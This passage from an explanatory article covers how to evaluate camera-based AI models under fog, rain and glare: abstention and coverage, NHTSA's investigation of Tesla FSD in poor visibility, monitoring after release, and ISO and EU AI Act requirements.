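error on accepted clips = wrong answers among accepted clips / clips accepted

Judging a deployed system requires both its error rate on the clips it accepts and the share of clips it accepts. A system that accepts only the easiest clip in a thousand may never be wrong, but it would reject too many clips to be usable.

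The next table continues the invented example. It shows model B with two ways of abstaining, each tested on 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy clips. When it never abstains, B gets 70 of the clear clips and 220 of the foggy clips wrong.

| Rule | Clear: coverage | Clear: error on accepted | Fog: coverage | Fog: error on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 7.0% | 100% | 22.0% |
| Reject when the model's confidence is low | 96% | 4.7% | 90% | 18.9% |
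| Reject when a quality check fails | 98% | 6.7% | 70% | 8.6% |

The confidence rule works well on clear clips but poorly in fog, where the model is often confident and wrong. The quality check rejects 300 foggy clips, of which the model would have got 160 wrong and 140 right. This is far better than rejecting 300 clips at random, which would leave the error at 22 per cent. A product could use both rules.

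The quality check is worth having if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the rejections it causes. In fog, it prevents 160 errors but causes 300 rejections, so a wrong answer must be more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a rejection for the check to be worthwhile. A forgery detector's rejection may take up a few minutes of a moderator's time, but a rejection that makes a car stop on a motorway can cause a crash.

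The rejection threshold, like a forgery detector's alarm threshold, should stay the same in every condition. For each distortion family, the evaluator should report coverage (the share of clips the system accepts) and the error on accepted clips. Plotting that error against coverage shows how the system would perform at other thresholds. It also allows a fair comparison of two systems by their errors at the same coverage.

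A quality check should be judged by how well it identifies clips that the model will get wrong, rather than by how well it recognises fog. It should pass a clip with thin fog if the model handles it well, but reject one with glare that a person barely notices if the glare causes the model to get the clip wrong.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

A US investigation shows how much can depend on such a check. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, using only cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

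The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in October 2024 after identifying four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and that month it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

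Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

A late alert is of little use even to an attentive driver. At 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so an alert about a stationary obstacle must come at least 109 metres, or 3.6 seconds, ahead of it. A test that counts any alert before the crash as a success would include alerts that come too late to prevent it, so the evaluator should measure the warning time and count late alerts as failures.

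In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, the agency asks for much of the evidence that such a test would produce:

- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, with the density of the fog or the visibility range where Tesla knows it;
- how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, and then to alert the driver;
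- how often two versions of the detection software were right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm;
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data for training and testing them.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If drivers notice the new alert less often, the system has become less safe even though the detection software is no worse. The agency also quotes Tesla's public statements, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they match the system's performance in testing or use.

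The nine crashes are not enough to calculate how risky FSD is in fog without the number of miles cars drove in fog with FSD on. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather. The crash count may also be too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The crashes do show a type of failure that an object-detection score would not reveal, in which the cameras have poor visibility and the driver learns of it too late.

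As of early December 2026, NHTSA had announced no decision on whether there is a safety defect, and Tesla had announced no recall over the issue. Tesla's answers to the agency's 24 questions were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on crash details and design changes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

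### Combined and unlisted distortions

Real distortions often occur together, and separate tests don't show what happens when they do. In the invented example, model A keeps 80/95 of its clear accuracy in rain and 82/95 of it at night. If the two effects simply multiplied, its accuracy on rainy nights would be

95 × (80/95) × (82/95) = 69 per cent.

The true figure could be much lower, because headlights reflect off a wet road and neither test includes those reflections. It could also be higher if rain and darkness hide the same objects. Comparing the measured score with 69 per cent shows which is the case.

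Testing every combination of distortions is rarely possible. Twelve distortion families make 66 pairs, or 1,650 settings with five severities per family. The evaluator can start with pairs that occur together in field records, such as smoke and blood in surgery, and with pairs that share a cause. For simulated clips, the evaluator should apply distortions in the order they affect real video, with rain first, then sensor noise, then compression.

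Some conditions will be missing from the list. A model's scores on held-out families suggest how well it handles unfamiliar conditions, but they do not measure how often such conditions occur. To estimate the frequency, the operator can take a random sample of field footage and count the clips that fit no listed family. If there are none among 300 independent clips, the true share is probably below 1 per cent, because when the count is zero, 3 divided by the sample size is an approximate 95 per cent upper limit.

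That limit bounds the overall score. In the dry city, B scores 91.5 per cent in the listed conditions. If 1 per cent of footage comes from unlisted conditions, B's overall accuracy is 90.6 per cent if it gets all of that footage wrong and 91.6 per cent if it gets it all right. Unlisted conditions therefore have little effect on average accuracy, but they may matter a great deal for safety, because 1 per cent of a large fleet's driving is many hours.

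For the wet city, the company could now make a claim like this:

"Model B is right on about 90 per cent of clips, give or take 1 point, when 60 per cent of them show clear weather, 25 per cent rain, 10 per cent darkness and 5 per cent fog. It is right on 78 per cent of foggy clips. With the quality check switched on, it answers 70 per cent of foggy clips and gets 9 per cent of those wrong. We have not tested it on rainy nights or in blowing dust."

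### Monitoring after release

Any number in that claim can go out of date. The weather changes with the seasons, the company may sell cars in a new region, and a software update can change the model's accuracy or the camera's picture.

A change in the weather mix is the easiest to track. If the operator labels the weather in 2,000 randomly chosen clips and finds fog in 2 per cent, the margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a rise to 3.2 per cent, at which B catches up with A in the dry city. The clips need to come from many different drives, because a hundred clips from one foggy morning are a poor measure of how common fog is over the season. The company can then recalculate the weighted scores with the new shares without running the models again.

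Checking accuracy within each condition takes more labels than checking overall accuracy. If 2 per cent of clips are foggy, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 40 foggy ones, and a measured accuracy of 78 per cent on those has a margin of error of 13 points. Choosing 400 foggy clips reduces the margin to 4 points, but the operator must then weight fog at its true 2 per cent share when calculating overall accuracy.

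The clips chosen for labeling should always include a random sample. Labeling only the clips that drivers complain about or the system rejects costs less, but it misses the cases in which the model was confidently wrong and nobody noticed. Between samples, a rising rejection rate, more disagreement between camera and radar, or more drivers taking over can point to a new problem without any labels. Simple measurements of the video, such as brightness, sharpness, lost packets and the frame rate that reaches the model, help to find the cause.

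Tesla's trouble identifying crashes shows why an operator should decide before release what to record. For each known crash, NHTSA asks for the software version, the number and type of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, and the speed at impact. An operator can log all of these automatically, along with whether the system was on.

Before each update, the company should rerun the stored distorted clips and compare the score for each distortion family with the previous version's. An update that adds 1 point in clear weather and loses 20 in fog would raise the weighted score in the dry city by 0.4 points. The company would know to stop the release only if it checked the fog score separately, against either the previous version's score or the minimum set for fog.

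### Standards and the law

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard that derives tests from hazards, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as fog blocking a working camera's view. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, and must keep watching for new ones after release. The standard sets no general accuracy figure, so a company must justify its own criteria, for example with weights, costs and minimum scores.

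The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers neural network robustness in general. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which aim to prove robustness. ISO later began work on a third part about statistical methods, which include most tests with distorted clips. The two published parts help an evaluator choose and document a method, but they do not set a pass mark for fog or packet loss.

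Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this, so safeguards around the model count as well as the model's accuracy. It covers adversarial inputs separately, under cybersecurity. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the accuracy users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, which for a surgical-tool segmenter would surely include smoke.

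None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the part of the Act that contains both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

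The three systems compared earlier fall under different rules. A surgical segmenter that counts as a high-risk medical device has until August 2028 to comply. A forgery detector is generally not high-risk on a social platform, but it is when police use it to judge the reliability of evidence. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) lists a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. In the original Act, that deadline was for such systems already on the market. Article 15 does not apply directly to a driving assistant, because cars have their own approval rules.

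Cooley says the delay happened mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Until they are ready, a developer who wants to meet Article 15 has to choose the distortions and pass marks and be prepared to defend them.
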